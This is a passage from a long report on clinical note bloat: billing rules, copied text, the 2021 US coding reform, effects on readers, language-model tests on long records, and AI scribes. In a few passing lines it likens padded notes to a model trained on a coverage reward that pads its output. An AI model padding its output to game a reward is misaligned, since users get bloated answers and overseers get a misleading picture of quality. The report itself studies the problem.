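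In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined a much wider range of writing, covering all 104 million notes on adult patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system from 2015 to 2020, including hospital notes and those by nurses and therapists. They counted a word as duplicate if it was part of a run of ten words already in the patient's record, whoever had written the earlier text. Of the 33 billion words, 50.1% were duplicates.

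Their measure included text duplicated from other authors' notes, which the Oregon one left out. That text made up 45.9% of the duplication. The measure still missed paraphrases, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher.

Steinkamp and colleagues report that the duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because their collection begins in January 2015. A passage copied from a 2014 note would be counted as new, and this error would become less common as the collection grew.

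They attribute the duplication largely to record software rather than visit levels. The software requires a new document for each visit and each author, so a clinician who wants to keep an important fact in view has to copy it forward. Daily progress notes and nursing care plans, which staff must keep current and comprehensive, contained a lot of duplicate text, while notes on single events, such as phone calls, contained much less. Medicare never paid for a nursing care plan by counting body systems, so the payment rules cannot explain all the duplication.

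### What happened when the counts ended

According to *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, CMS acknowledged in 2017 that the guidelines were potentially outdated, especially those for the history and examination. On 1 January 2021, CMS stopped using those two components to set the level of an office visit. Doctors now choose the level by decision-making or by time, and record whatever history and examination they consider medically appropriate.

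Under the new rules, the short note about the man with the cough supports level 4 without the four added phrases. If notes had been long only because payment depended on counting items, they should have started to shrink when the rules changed.

Healio's *Billing code updates intended to reduce EHR time* (2022) reports that a national study by Nate Apathy and colleagues found "no meaningful changes" in note length or time spent on records in the first four months under the new rules. Doctors evidently noticed the rules, because they changed how they billed. Level 3 visits fell by 2.41 percentage points to 38.5% of the total as doctors moved towards higher levels, according to Physician's Weekly.

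A longer series comes from Epic Research, part of the company that makes the widely used Epic record software. In *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'*, Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.7 billion notes by 166,318 outpatient clinicians. The average note grew by 8.1%, from 4,628 characters in May 2020 to 5,002 in April 2023. Notes grew by only 1.3% between December 2020 and December 2021, the first year of the reform, but by 5.5% over the next sixteen months. Although notes got longer, the time spent writing each one fell from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes.

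Clinicians varied widely around the average. About 40% shortened their notes, and the tenth who cut the most went from 5,315 characters to 3,733. They came from many specialties, including surgery and psychiatry, so shorter notes were feasible in very different kinds of practice. The tenth with the largest increase went from 3,601 characters to 5,688. The 40% cannot be read as the share who responded to the reform, because some clinicians would shorten their notes in any three-year period and the report gives no comparable figure from before the reform.

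Bartelt and colleagues also link shorter notes to less use of copying and of tools that insert text, but their table supports only the link with inserted text. In organisations where notes became shorter, the share of inserted text fell from 59.6% to 57.2%, while the copied share rose slightly, from 15.2% to 15.4%. The copied share did rise more where notes became longer, from 17.1% to 18.9%.

Researchers outside Epic found a similarly small effect on time. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2023) followed 18,392 physicians who used software from Cerner, a competitor. Documentation time did not fall in the first four months. A year after the baseline period, it was 7 to 16 seconds lower per visit, depending on the specialty, but it had already been declining before the reform. CMS had predicted a saving of 19 seconds.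 The study did not measure note length, and physicians may have spent any time they saved on other parts of the note.

A later survey supports that possibility. In *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025) questioned 87 physicians at one academic centre that had trained its staff in the new rules. 84% of them reported spending less time and effort on the list of symptoms by body system, and 41% reported spending less on the history and examination. But 27% reported spending more on the assessment and plan, where doctors set out their decisions, and hardly any reported spending less. Measured writing time barely changed.

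The physicians may have had more time for the part of the note that matters most. The reform also gave them a financial reason to write more there, since decision-making now determined the billing level. Among the 56 who answered both surveys, the average rating of their documentation rose from 5.7 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale from billing to clinical relevance. The notes may therefore have improved without becoming shorter, which a measure of length would not detect. The AMA, which had helped design the new rules, funded the survey, and nobody checked the notes.

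These studies suggest that ending a reward for padding will not remove the padding. They provide much weaker evidence about whether the reward created it. After 2021, an unnecessary line about joint pain added nothing to the payment, but there was no penalty for keeping it, and deleting it from a template took effort. Setting a criterion's weight to zero in a coverage reward would be similar, because it gives a model no reason to stop meeting that criterion. CMS did not test a penalty for length or irrelevance.

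Studies of the reform also lack a control group, because the rules changed for the whole country at once. During the same period, the pandemic altered office care and more patients gained online access to their notes. *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation*, a review of earlier research, includes two studies that found notes became longer with such access and one that found a gradual decline after a brief rise. Notes might have grown even faster without the reform.

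### Habit, copying, lawsuits and quality reporting

Habit is a plausible reason for the slow response. In an article for Penn LDI, a health policy institute, Apathy suggested that doctors had developed their writing styles over years and might need more time to change them. A family physician writing for the AAFP, a professional association, recalled fearing that auditors would object to shorter notes. This doctor's notes stayed much the same for the first few months and then became shorter. If many doctors behaved this way, a study that ended in April 2021 would have missed the change. But the Epic series ran for two more years, and average note length was still rising.

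The Oregon data also suggest that note length depends on when a clinician trained or was hired. Notes were 1.8% longer for each later year in which a clinician had joined the hospital, even among colleagues writing in the same year. Clinicians who joined in 2018 would be expected to write notes about 26% longer than those of similar clinicians who joined in 2005. Rule and colleagues could not explain the difference, but clinicians may have kept the style they learned when they started.

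The evidence for copying is stronger than for the other rival causes. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied 60,127 daily notes written in an Oregon intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022, before the reform reached hospital stays. Notes by residents (doctors in training) became 21% longer, and the copied share of their text rose from 42% to 56%. Notes by the senior doctors supervising them grew only 2%, with no increase in copying.

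Residents and senior doctors cared for the same patients under the same payment rules, so those rules alone cannot explain why only the residents' notes grew substantially. Billing pressure may still have contributed, because a senior doctor can rely on a resident's note instead of repeating it. Residents also wrote longer notes on days when they had more notes to write. This fits the idea that busy writers lack the time to cut, and would be odd if length reflected care and effort.

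Copying text is also a way to meet the billing counts, so it is only partly a rival to payment as an explanation for long notes. A copying tool makes extra text easy to add, and a payment rule can make adding it worthwhile. The same is true of templates, so a correlation between templated text and note length cannot show whether the tool or the payment rule was responsible.

Fear of litigation can lengthen records even when payment does not depend on the items recorded. Mehta, Rattan and D'Cruz (2025), in *Note bloat*, describe the problem in British dentistry, where American visit levels do not apply. They blame dentists' fear of lawsuits and of their regulator, as well as templates, software prompts and poor training. All three work for the regulator or for organisations that defend dentists, so they know how records are used in disputes. But they do not measure how long the records are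 or how much of the text is defensive.

They also reject the saying that an unrecorded event did not happen. CMS's guide presents a nearly identical saying as a principle of good documentation: "If it is not documented, it has not been done." Lawyers and payers thus encourage the same behaviour, because a missing sentence may lose the writer money or a legal defence, while an extra sentence mostly burdens the reader.

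Quality reporting gives clinicians another reason to add items. In an editorial quoted by Medical Xpress (2018), three American physicians blamed some low-value documentation on "meaningful use", a federal programme that paid doctors to use electronic records in specified ways. They added that payment schemes meant to reward good care also required documentation. Henry's *Half of words in clinical notes copied, pasted from prior visits* reports a similar complaint from Christine Sinsky of the AMA about screening patients for the sake of performance measurement. These programmes also pay for recorded items, and the 2021 reform left them in place. None of the studies described here measured how much text they add.

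### Notes in other countries

The same three physicians, Lance Downing, David Bates and Christopher Longhurst, compared American notes with those from other countries where doctors also used Epic. White (2018) reports in *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking* that the American notes were about four times as long on average. Notes elsewhere tended to contain only essential clinical information, while American notes also included material for compliance and reimbursement.

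A fourfold difference between users of the same software is strong evidence that copying tools and templates do not produce long notes by themselves. It is weaker evidence about billing, because countries also differ in how often patients sue, what regulators require, how long visits last and how hospitals set up the software. The physicians published the figure in an editorial and did not separate these influences.

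A very small interview study points more directly to money. *Comparing International Experiences With Electronic Health Records Among Emergency Medicine Physicians* (Garcia and Crenner, 2022) reports interviews with six doctors in Kansas and six in Norway. The Americans raised financial influences on record-keeping 37 times and the Norwegians six times. The Norwegians complained more about complicated software and faulty hardware. However, the two groups also used different record systems and worked in different kinds of emergency department, so billing was far from the only difference between them.

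The effects of American billing rules may also spread through the templates and default settings of American software. According to anecdotal accounts in *Protecting healing relationships in the age of electronic health records*, British hospitals that imported this software for inpatient care had some of the same overdocumentation, even though they had never billed Medicare.

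## What long records do to their readers

Critics of note bloat usually describe a chain of events. Notes grow, clinicians read less of them, an important item escapes notice, someone makes a wrong or late decision, and a patient comes to harm. Colicchio, Cimino and Del Fiol (2019), in *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption*, describe most of this chain and cite research that connects buried data with safety hazards and poor decisions. But their article is a commentary, based on their own experience and a selection of studies. The evidence for the separate links gets weaker towards the end of the chain:

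| Link | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| There is more text than a reader has time for | Counts of notes and words in one health system | Strong |
| Readers skip much of it | Viewing logs and small eye-tracking studies | Fairly good, but indirect on the effect of length |
| They miss important items | One randomised simulation and one survey | Moderate |
| They decide wrongly or late | Clinicians' reports about themselves | Weak |
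| Patients come to harm | Case reports and studies of copying | Weak |

### How much there is to read

Emergency doctors often treat people they have never met, so they depend heavily on old notes. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes already on file at 730,968 emergency visits by adults in one academic health system. In 2006, the median patient arrived with 5 earlier notes, containing 1,735 words. By 2022, the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby-Dick*.

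At 250 words a minute, the median 2022 chart would take almost four hours to read. An emergency doctor who sees three new patients an hour has 20 minutes for each, and the examination, tests and treatment leave a few minutes at most for the chart. Even if half the words were duplicates, as in the Pennsylvania records described in the previous section, the rest would take about two hours to read.

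The thirtyfold growth is partly an artefact of nearly empty early charts, because the health system introduced its electronic record in 2006. Between 2010 and 2022, the median word count rose about fivefold, mostly because the number of notes almost quadrupled. Dividing the medians suggests that the typical note grew only from about 130 words to about 160. The notes counted include phone messages and nursing entries, many of them probably short. Trimming each note would solve only part of the problem, because the doctor would still have 359 documents to choose from.

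A long chart also has benefits. Patterson and colleagues cite research in which access to earlier records improved emergency doctors' diagnoses. A long chart is more likely to contain the fact a doctor needs, but it also makes that fact harder to find.

### What readers open and what they skip

*Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, 2021) examined 4,938 daily notes by 418 authors at two teaching hospitals of the University of Washington. The notes averaged 886 words. Payne's team used audit software to see who had opened 250 of them. Staff opened each note 16 times on average, although some doctors believe that hardly anyone reads daily notes. The readers included many people other than doctors and bedside nurses.

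Colleagues could not see a note until its author signed it, and authors signed 29% of notes after 4 pm. Notes signed before noon got more views in the next twelve hours than notes signed in the afternoon, especially from doctors, who mostly work days. Nurses opened late notes about as often as early ones. If long notes take longer to finish, they could lose some readers by being signed later, but the study did not test that. It also did not report whether longer notes got fewer views, and the log recorded only that someone opened a note, not how much of it they read.

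Payne's team also held focus groups, in which readers disagreed about which parts of the notes were useful. Nurses and therapists liked detailed notes and asked for more about discharge plans, but would have removed the laboratory and radiology sections. Hospital leaders wanted to keep the medication list. Some of the doctors who wrote the notes preferred a short account of what had changed that day, while others valued a running history of the whole stay.

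*What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?* (Brown, Marquard and colleagues, 2014) tracked the eye movements of ten hospitalists, doctors who look after hospital inpatients, as they read three notes. Each doctor then gave a simulated handoff, the spoken summary for a colleague taking over. The doctors spent the most time on the "Impression and Plan" section and read it slowly. They moved quickly through medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results, even when these sections were longer. Only 9% of what they said in the handoff came from outside the impression and plan.

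This is good evidence that doctors skip imported data, though from a small sample. It does not show that they lose anything by skipping it. They may know where to look up a laboratory result when they need one, and a handoff is mostly about the plan. Reading time is also an imperfect guide to what a reader takes from a section. In another eye-tracking study, with seven participants and four patient cases, the time people spent on a section was unrelated to how much of their summary came from it.

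Readers may also skip notes for reasons unrelated to bloat. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* reports that ophthalmologists and their staff did very little manual review of notes and suggests time pressure and inefficient software as possible reasons.

A doctor who is short of time will leave part of a long chart unread, but it is harder to know whether that part contains anything they needed.

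### What readers miss

The most direct test was a randomised simulation at an academic hospital. Twenty critical care doctors searched the records of intensive-care patients, whom the researchers described as actively bleeding, and answered clinical questions about them. Each doctor used the hospital's standard electronic record for some patients and a new display for others. The display showed only the data intensive-care staff were most likely to need, grouped by body system.

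| Median result | Standard record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Data points per patient | 1,008 | 102 |
| Errors per doctor | 2 | 0.5 |
| Seconds per patient | 112 to 145 | 54 to 93 |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 58 | 38.8 |

Because the researchers assigned the displays at random, the display very probably caused the difference. But the new display both removed data and organised what remained, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from having less to look at. The test also suited the new display, whose designers had chosen the data for this kind of reader. A doctor who needed one of the 900 or so missing items would have done worse with it. The items were also mostly separate data points, so the result may not apply to paragraphs in a note.

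Better organisation can help even when nothing is removed. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier prototype that saved clinicians time by highlighting the new information in each note. This suggests that repetition slows readers partly because they have to tell new text from old. Zhang and colleagues found this hard to automate. Their best software caught 87% of the new statements, but 38% of what it marked as new was not. People also struggled, and four medical students who marked new information in the same notes agreed only moderately.

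The best-known survey on missed information is about alerts rather than notes. Singh, Spitzmueller and colleagues surveyed US Department of Veterans Affairs practitioners online between June and November 2010 for *Primary care practitioners' views on test result management in EHR-enabled health systems*. Of the 5,001 practitioners invited, 2,590 responded, according to I.M. Matters (2013). ECRI's *"Information Overload" Cited for Missed Test Results in EHRs* (2013) reports that respondents received an average of 63 alerts about test results a day, and that nearly 70% said this was more than they could manage effectively. It also reports that 56% said the system made it possible to miss results, and 30% said they had missed results themselves.

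That last figure is the share of respondents who said that, in the past year, they had "missed abnormal lab or imaging test results that led to delayed patient care". It covers both missed results and delayed care, but relies on memory for both. Practitioners can't report results they never found out they had missed, so the true share may be higher. It could also be lower, because nearly half of those invited did not respond, and people who had had trouble with alerts may have been more likely to take part. The survey also had no comparison group of practitioners who received fewer alerts. It is reasonable evidence that overloaded clinicians believe they miss things, but it provides little evidence on whether a sixty-statement note would cause the same trouble.

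### Errors inside the notes

Careful readers can also be misled if the text is false, and copying is an obvious way for text to become false. Suppose the doctor of the man with the cough copies "blood test in two weeks" into the next month's note. The phrase was true when first written, but now it suggests that the test hasn't happened yet.

Grattan and colleagues looked for such errors in 173 of the residents' notes from the Oregon intensive care unit, all written in 2022. One reviewer compared the copied text in each note with medication records, orders, test results, imaging reports and specialists' recommendations from the 24 hours before the resident finished the note. The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86% of notes had at least one. The errors were of three types:

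- Omissions made up 61%. For example, a patient was receiving an antibiotic that the plan did not mention.
- Errors of commission, where the note contradicted the record, made up 28%. One note said the team was withholding a drug that the patient was still getting.
- Out-of-date statements made up 11%. One note described the team stopping a heart drug that it had since restarted.

Of the 521 errors, 450 were in the assessment and plan, the kind of section the doctors in the eye-tracking study read most slowly. Skimming the rest of the note would not have protected doctors from those errors.

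Out-of-date statements were more common in notes with a larger share of copied text (a correlation of 0.22) and in notes written later in a patient's stay (0.15). Both correlations are weak, but they are consistent with copied text becoming outdated over time. Omissions and errors of commission did not correlate with the share of copied text.

The total number of errors in a note did not correlate with its length, which is evidence against the simple claim that length causes error. With 173 notes, a correlation as small as 0.15 would have been statistically significant, so a moderately strong relationship would probably have shown up, though a weaker one could still exist. The omissions are further evidence against that claim. The notes had a median length of 11,494 characters, and their most common fault was missing information. A note can have poor precision and poor recall at once, and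 adding the wrong kind of text will not improve either.

In the study by Grattan and colleagues, a single reviewer made all the judgements. The reviewer checked only copied text, so the results cannot show that copying produces more errors than typing. Some supposed errors may reflect orders that came after the resident had signed. The researchers also did not assess whether the errors mattered clinically.

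Payne's team made a small attempt to measure the risk from copied text. One physician compared 88 pairs of successive daily notes and judged that copied text created minimal or some risk in 26% of them. A second physician found the same in 17% of 29 pairs. In a typical minimal-risk example, a note written the day after an operation still said surgeons would operate "today". Neither reviewer found a case of major risk. That is reassuring about the typical copied sentence, but a true rate of about 3% could still produce no cases in 88 pairs, and 3% would be a lot of notes in a large hospital.

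### From a misleading note to a harmed patient

Zhang and colleagues retell a published case of serious harm. An admission note said that a patient would receive heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors copied the statement into new notes for four days, but nobody ordered the drug. The patient later returned to hospital with a clot in the lung.

The case shows that a copied sentence can contribute to a grave mistake, but it is weak evidence about the effect of length. The heparin statement was dangerous because it was false, and it would have been just as false in a note of ten statements, where more readers would have seen it. A case report also does not show how often such mistakes happen.

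Grattan and colleagues cite studies of larger groups of patients that associate heavy duplication with readmissions and hospital-acquired infections. But sicker patients stay longer, so they accumulate more copied notes and have more chances to catch an infection. Evidence from an intervention would be more convincing, and Grattan and colleagues also cite research in which a ban on copying reduced readmissions, although the ban did not stop copying permanently. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) more cautiously describes limits on copying as "linked to" better inpatient care.

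Even if the ban did reduce readmissions, it would have removed stale and false statements as well as surplus text, and it may have made doctors think harder about what they wrote. None of this research isolates the effect of length. The claim that accurate but unnecessary text harms patients is therefore inferred from the earlier links and from clinicians' reports about themselves. The inference is reasonable, since doctors can't act on a statement they never reach, but no one knows how often this changes a patient's outcome.

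### If software does the reading

Language models can already read a whole chart in one go. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a chart's length matters little to them when it comes from repetition, but matters more when it comes from irrelevant or misleading text.

*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, software that deletes template text and all but the first instance of each copied passage. TRACE removed 47.3% of the text from the records of 1,000 Stanford patients. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can take in about a million tokens at once, extract facts from original and shortened records. For 276 liver transplant patients, shortening raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.004. For 100 deliveries, it lowered the score by 0.009. Predictions of outcomes such as readmission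 and survival also barely changed.

So the model did not need the repeated text, which did almost no harm beyond costing money. Shortening saved an average of 220,167 tokens per patient, and Cahoon and colleagues project net savings of $1.00 million to $13.58 million over three years for a large medical centre that runs one query per patient encounter. Extraction tests may understate the harm of repetition, though, because a fact that appears five times is easier to find than one that appears once. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy* reports that removing repeated text improved results in a different task, learning how to manage patients on ventilators.

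Irrelevant text can do more damage than repetition. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on medical exam questions with one irrelevant sentence added to each. In one question about a virus, the patient joked that a mystery novel had a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o treated the joke as a clue and chose the wrong virus. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9%. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

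This was a harsh test because each added sentence used a term from one of the wrong answers, whereas a note about an old appendix operation rarely points to a particular wrong diagnosis. Exam questions also contain little irrelevant detail, so a model has some reason to treat everything in them as a clue. Scores fell by only about 4% on average for proprietary models, against about 11% for general open models, and models with the best original scores tended to drop least. Today's stronger models would probably drop even less. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) found a similar weakness on questions for neurosurgeons and warns that copied and templated text could confuse models in the same way. The results of Cahoon and colleagues suggest that such text mostly does not confuse models, at least when they are extracting facts.

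Real records add the problem of finding the relevant facts. Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ObGynLongBench*, gave 17 models 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in 976 real pregnancies. Each model answered every question three times: with only the relevant facts, with the patient's full history up to that point, and with only the records from the same day. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models:

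| Model | Relevant facts | Full history | Same-day records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 68.7 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4 | 64.9 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.4 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 64.0 | 41.3 | 48.1 |

Every model did worse with the full history than with only the relevant facts, by 7.6 to 22.7 points. Surplus text doesn't explain all of that loss, because picking out the relevant facts is already part of the reasoning. But 14 of the 17 models did better with the full history than with only the same-day records, so cutting the older material would have made most of them less accurate. The best results from the records came from agents that first worked out what the decision required and then searched for it.

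Accuracy also fell as histories got longer, but longer histories may belong to more complicated pregnancies. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), which acknowledges the same difficulty, reports that several larger models lost little accuracy on longer records, while some small ones lost a lot. The position of a fact may also matter. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports a success rate of only 6.7% with the full record when the relevant information was near the middle, but this was a proof of concept with 83 instructions in total. Most of these tests used small or inexpensive models, so they probably understate what the best current models can do.

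AI systems also write some of the text that other AI systems will read. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested how this affects summaries of hospital records. The researchers added notes to the records of 300 hospital stays until the added notes made up between 5% and 50% of the text. Models then summarised each stay, and the researchers compared these summaries with the clinician's own. Copied passages and template text made little difference to the main model's summaries, which agrees with the results from Stanford.

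When AI-written summaries filled half the record, another model rated the accuracy of new summaries of that record 0.43 to 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when template text or copied snippets took up the same space. The effect was modest, about half as large as the ordinary variation between runs, but it appeared in all seven models on a measure of overlap with the clinician's summary. Copied notes rephrased by an AI system did not cause the same decline, so it came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their wording.

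When AI notes made up a quarter of the record, the main model's summaries contained about four more claims than when copied notes took their place. A smaller share of their claims appeared in the clinician's version, but the share that contradicted it hardly changed. So most of the additions were things the clinician had not thought worth including, which made the summaries less precise. The prompt for the inserted notes had set a target length and asked for more supporting detail, so padding in the notes seems to have led to padding in the summaries.

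Liu and colleagues also planted a single unsupported possibility in a note, such as a diagnosis that the doctors had "not excluded". The main model repeated it in 24.6% of summaries when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The model nearly always presented it as uncertain, as instructed, so in a sense the summaries were faithful to a record that was wrong. The summaries' overall quality ratings did not detectably change.

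A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of these cases and judged 14 of the planted diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of the 14 had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or a change in care. In the record of the man with the cough, a stray "heart failure not excluded" could lead to a heart scan.

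## AI scribes and the length of visit notes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a clinical visit and drafts the note. Wolfe and Welsh (2026), in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, count scribes among the most widely used generative AI products in healthcare. Like a template, a scribe lets the doctor add text with almost no effort. But a scribe also selects what to include at each visit, so how it selects could lengthen or shorten notes across a whole health system.

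### How a recorded visit becomes a note

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Suki, a commercial scribe, writes a note. The software retrieves information about the patient and the visit from the medical record, then transcribes the conversation. A language model summarises this material as a structured note suited to the doctor's specialty. A hospital can also build a scribe from a general-purpose model. Singapore General Hospital's scribe runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o without fine-tuning (extra training for the task), according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*.

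Selection starts before the model writes anything, because a microphone only picks up sound. If the doctor listens to the lungs of the man with the cough without commenting, the transcript contains no finding. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Many of them now describe examinations aloud so that the scribe can record them.

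The model then decides which parts of the transcript belong in the note. The man might mention his cough, his new job and a cousin's asthma. A template limits where the text can go. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, report that the draft at Stanford fills four sections (history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan), which doctors can place inside their existing templates. Finally, the doctor edits and signs the note, so the signed version may contain a lot of text that the scribe did not write.

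### What is known about training and scoring

Vendors disclose little about how they train these models. Palm and colleagues report only that Suki uses its own models and fine-tuned models from other companies. None of the studies described here documents a coverage reward, so a wordy draft is not evidence that a vendor used one.

One vendor's way of scoring drafts is public. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, evaluated a scribe at the University of California, Davis, whose vendor calculates the share of each draft that doctors retain:

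share retained = 1 − (words added, replaced or deleted) / (words in the final note)

Suppose the scribe drafts 600 words about the man with the cough, of which 200 are worth keeping. If his doctor signs the draft without changes, the score is 100%. If the doctor deletes the other 400 words, the formula gives −100%, because it divides 400 edits by the 200 words that remain. A draft of 150 words to which the doctor adds 50 scores 75%.

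Unlike a coverage reward, this formula can penalise padding heavily, but only if doctors delete the padding. If they are too busy to edit, the long draft gets the best score of the three. Taylor and colleagues treat the figure as a way to monitor quality, not as a training target.

### Thoroughness against succinctness

Researchers often rate notes with the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which scores nine qualities from 1 to 5. Two studies compared AI drafts with clinicians' notes on the same eight of these qualities.

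Palm and colleagues used recordings of 97 visits in five specialties. For each visit, a physician who had not been present wrote a note from the recording and transcript the AI scribe used. Two reviewers rated both notes without knowing which one the scribe had written.

In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) studied hospital outpatients on Australia's Gold Coast. They ran a scribe silently during 18 visits and compared its drafts with the notes clinicians wrote as usual. One senior clinician from the project team scored every note.

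| Item | What a good note does | Suki study: physician | Suki study: AI | Gold Coast: clinician | Gold Coast: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Contains nothing incorrect | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.83 | 4.67 |
| Thorough | Covers every issue important to the patient | 3.80 | 4.22 | 3.94 | 4.56 |
| Useful | Gives relevant information or analysis | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.33 | 4.61 |
| Organized | Helps the reader follow the patient's course | 4.01 | 4.19 | 3.89 | 4.67 |
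| Comprehensible | Is clear and unambiguous | 4.19 | 4.26 | 4.33 | 4.56 |
| Succinct | Is brief and free of redundancy | 4.40 | 3.72 | 4.17 | 4.61 |
| Synthesized | Reflects an understanding of the patient and a plan | 4.22 | 4.09 | 4.28 | 4.50 |
| Internally consistent | Does not contradict itself | 4.47 | 4.31 | 4.78 | 4.89 |

The Suki results resemble those of the training experiment, though the differences are much smaller. The scribe's largest gain was in thoroughness, and its largest loss was in succinctness. The reviewers still preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%.

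Their preferences varied by specialty. Both cardiology reviewers preferred the AI notes more often, while both reviewers in obstetrics and gynaecology preferred the physician's. One physician wrote all the reference notes in each specialty, so these preferences may partly reflect how well that physician wrote. The researchers also included Suki staff.

On the Gold Coast, the AI drafts scored higher than notes from ordinary clinics for both thoroughness and succinctness. This comparison was easier for the scribe, because ordinary notes can be both incomplete and repetitive. The evidence is also weak, because it comes from 18 pairs of notes and one rater, who was on the project team. Clinicians who used the scribe later in the trial often said its notes needed to be more concise.

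In the largest comparison independent of vendors, published by Ashok Reddy and colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, clinicians' notes scored higher than AI scribes' notes in every case. Eleven scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Federal Practitioner reports that the AI notes were worse on all ten qualities in a modified PDQI-9, including thoroughness and succinctness. In a case of back pain, the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3.

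A scribe can therefore improve on both completeness and brevity, or do badly on both. Reddy's team couldn't report results for individual products because of contractual limits, so the average may hide some good ones. The recordings were also difficult. Two had non-English accents, one had background noise, and one had a speaker in a medical mask. The gaps were wider with the noise and the mask. As in the other two studies, the raters scored drafts that no clinician had edited.

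Only one item on the PDQI-9 directly penalises extra text, so a note can lose points for succinctness and regain them for thoroughness and organisation. In the Suki study, physicians' notes and the scribe's notes differed by two thirds of a point in succinctness, but their averages across all items were almost the same (4.25 for physicians and 4.20 for the scribe).

### Whether notes get longer

Some measurements show longer notes with a scribe, and others show shorter ones. Preiksaitis and colleagues analysed 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department, 18.2% of which involved a scribe. After adjusting for differences among patients and among doctors, they found that notes were 690 characters shorter with a scribe, or about 6% of the average length without one.

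Doctors chose when to use the scribe and used it more for younger and less seriously ill patients. The unadjusted difference in note length was 1,645 characters, so adjustment removed more than half of it. Other factors the team could not measure may explain some of the rest.

A smaller emergency medicine study by Morey and colleagues appears to conflict with this, but it doesn't show that notes were longer with an AI scribe. Wolfe and Welsh report that physicians in that study contributed more characters to notes with an AI scribe than with a human scribe. That figure counts only what the physicians contributed, and human scribes do much of the typing for a doctor.

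Two outpatient studies provide better evidence that notes got longer. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) followed 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania. The total length of their notes rose from about 203,000 characters a week to 244,000, an increase of 20.6%, or 15.5% after adjusting for workload and other factors. Time spent on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment.

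*Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* found a smaller increase among 92 clinicians. Their average progress note grew from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, or 4.9%, between the three months before they started using a scribe and the three months after. Both studies compare the same clinicians before and after adoption, and American notes were already getting longer. But Epic's national figures showed growth of 5.5% over sixteen months, so the general trend probably accounts for only a small part of either increase.

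DAX Copilot can write too much or too little. One of the Pennsylvania clinicians complained about wordy histories, and another complained that the scribe had reduced long conversations to one or two short sentences. Notes became shorter at Stanford, which used the same scribe. The setting may matter as much as the model, because a summary could replace a long template in one clinic and add to a brief typed note in another.

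### What clinicians cut and what they add

Drafts show a scribe's tendencies better than signed notes do. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, compared drafts with final versions for 35,439 notes at Irvine. They used a dictionary to count everyday health terms, such as "high blood pressure", and their clinical equivalents, such as "hypertension". Everyday terms fell by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1% between draft and final version. Clinical terms would have risen if clinicians had simply translated everyday terms into them.

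Clinicians were evidently cutting text as well as rewording it. The median note lost only 18 everyday terms, while the mean loss was about 30, so a minority of heavily edited notes accounts for much of the fall. Of the 207 clinicians whose editing habits the team could classify, 28 cut about eight times as many everyday terms per section as the 175 moderate editors, and four changed nothing.

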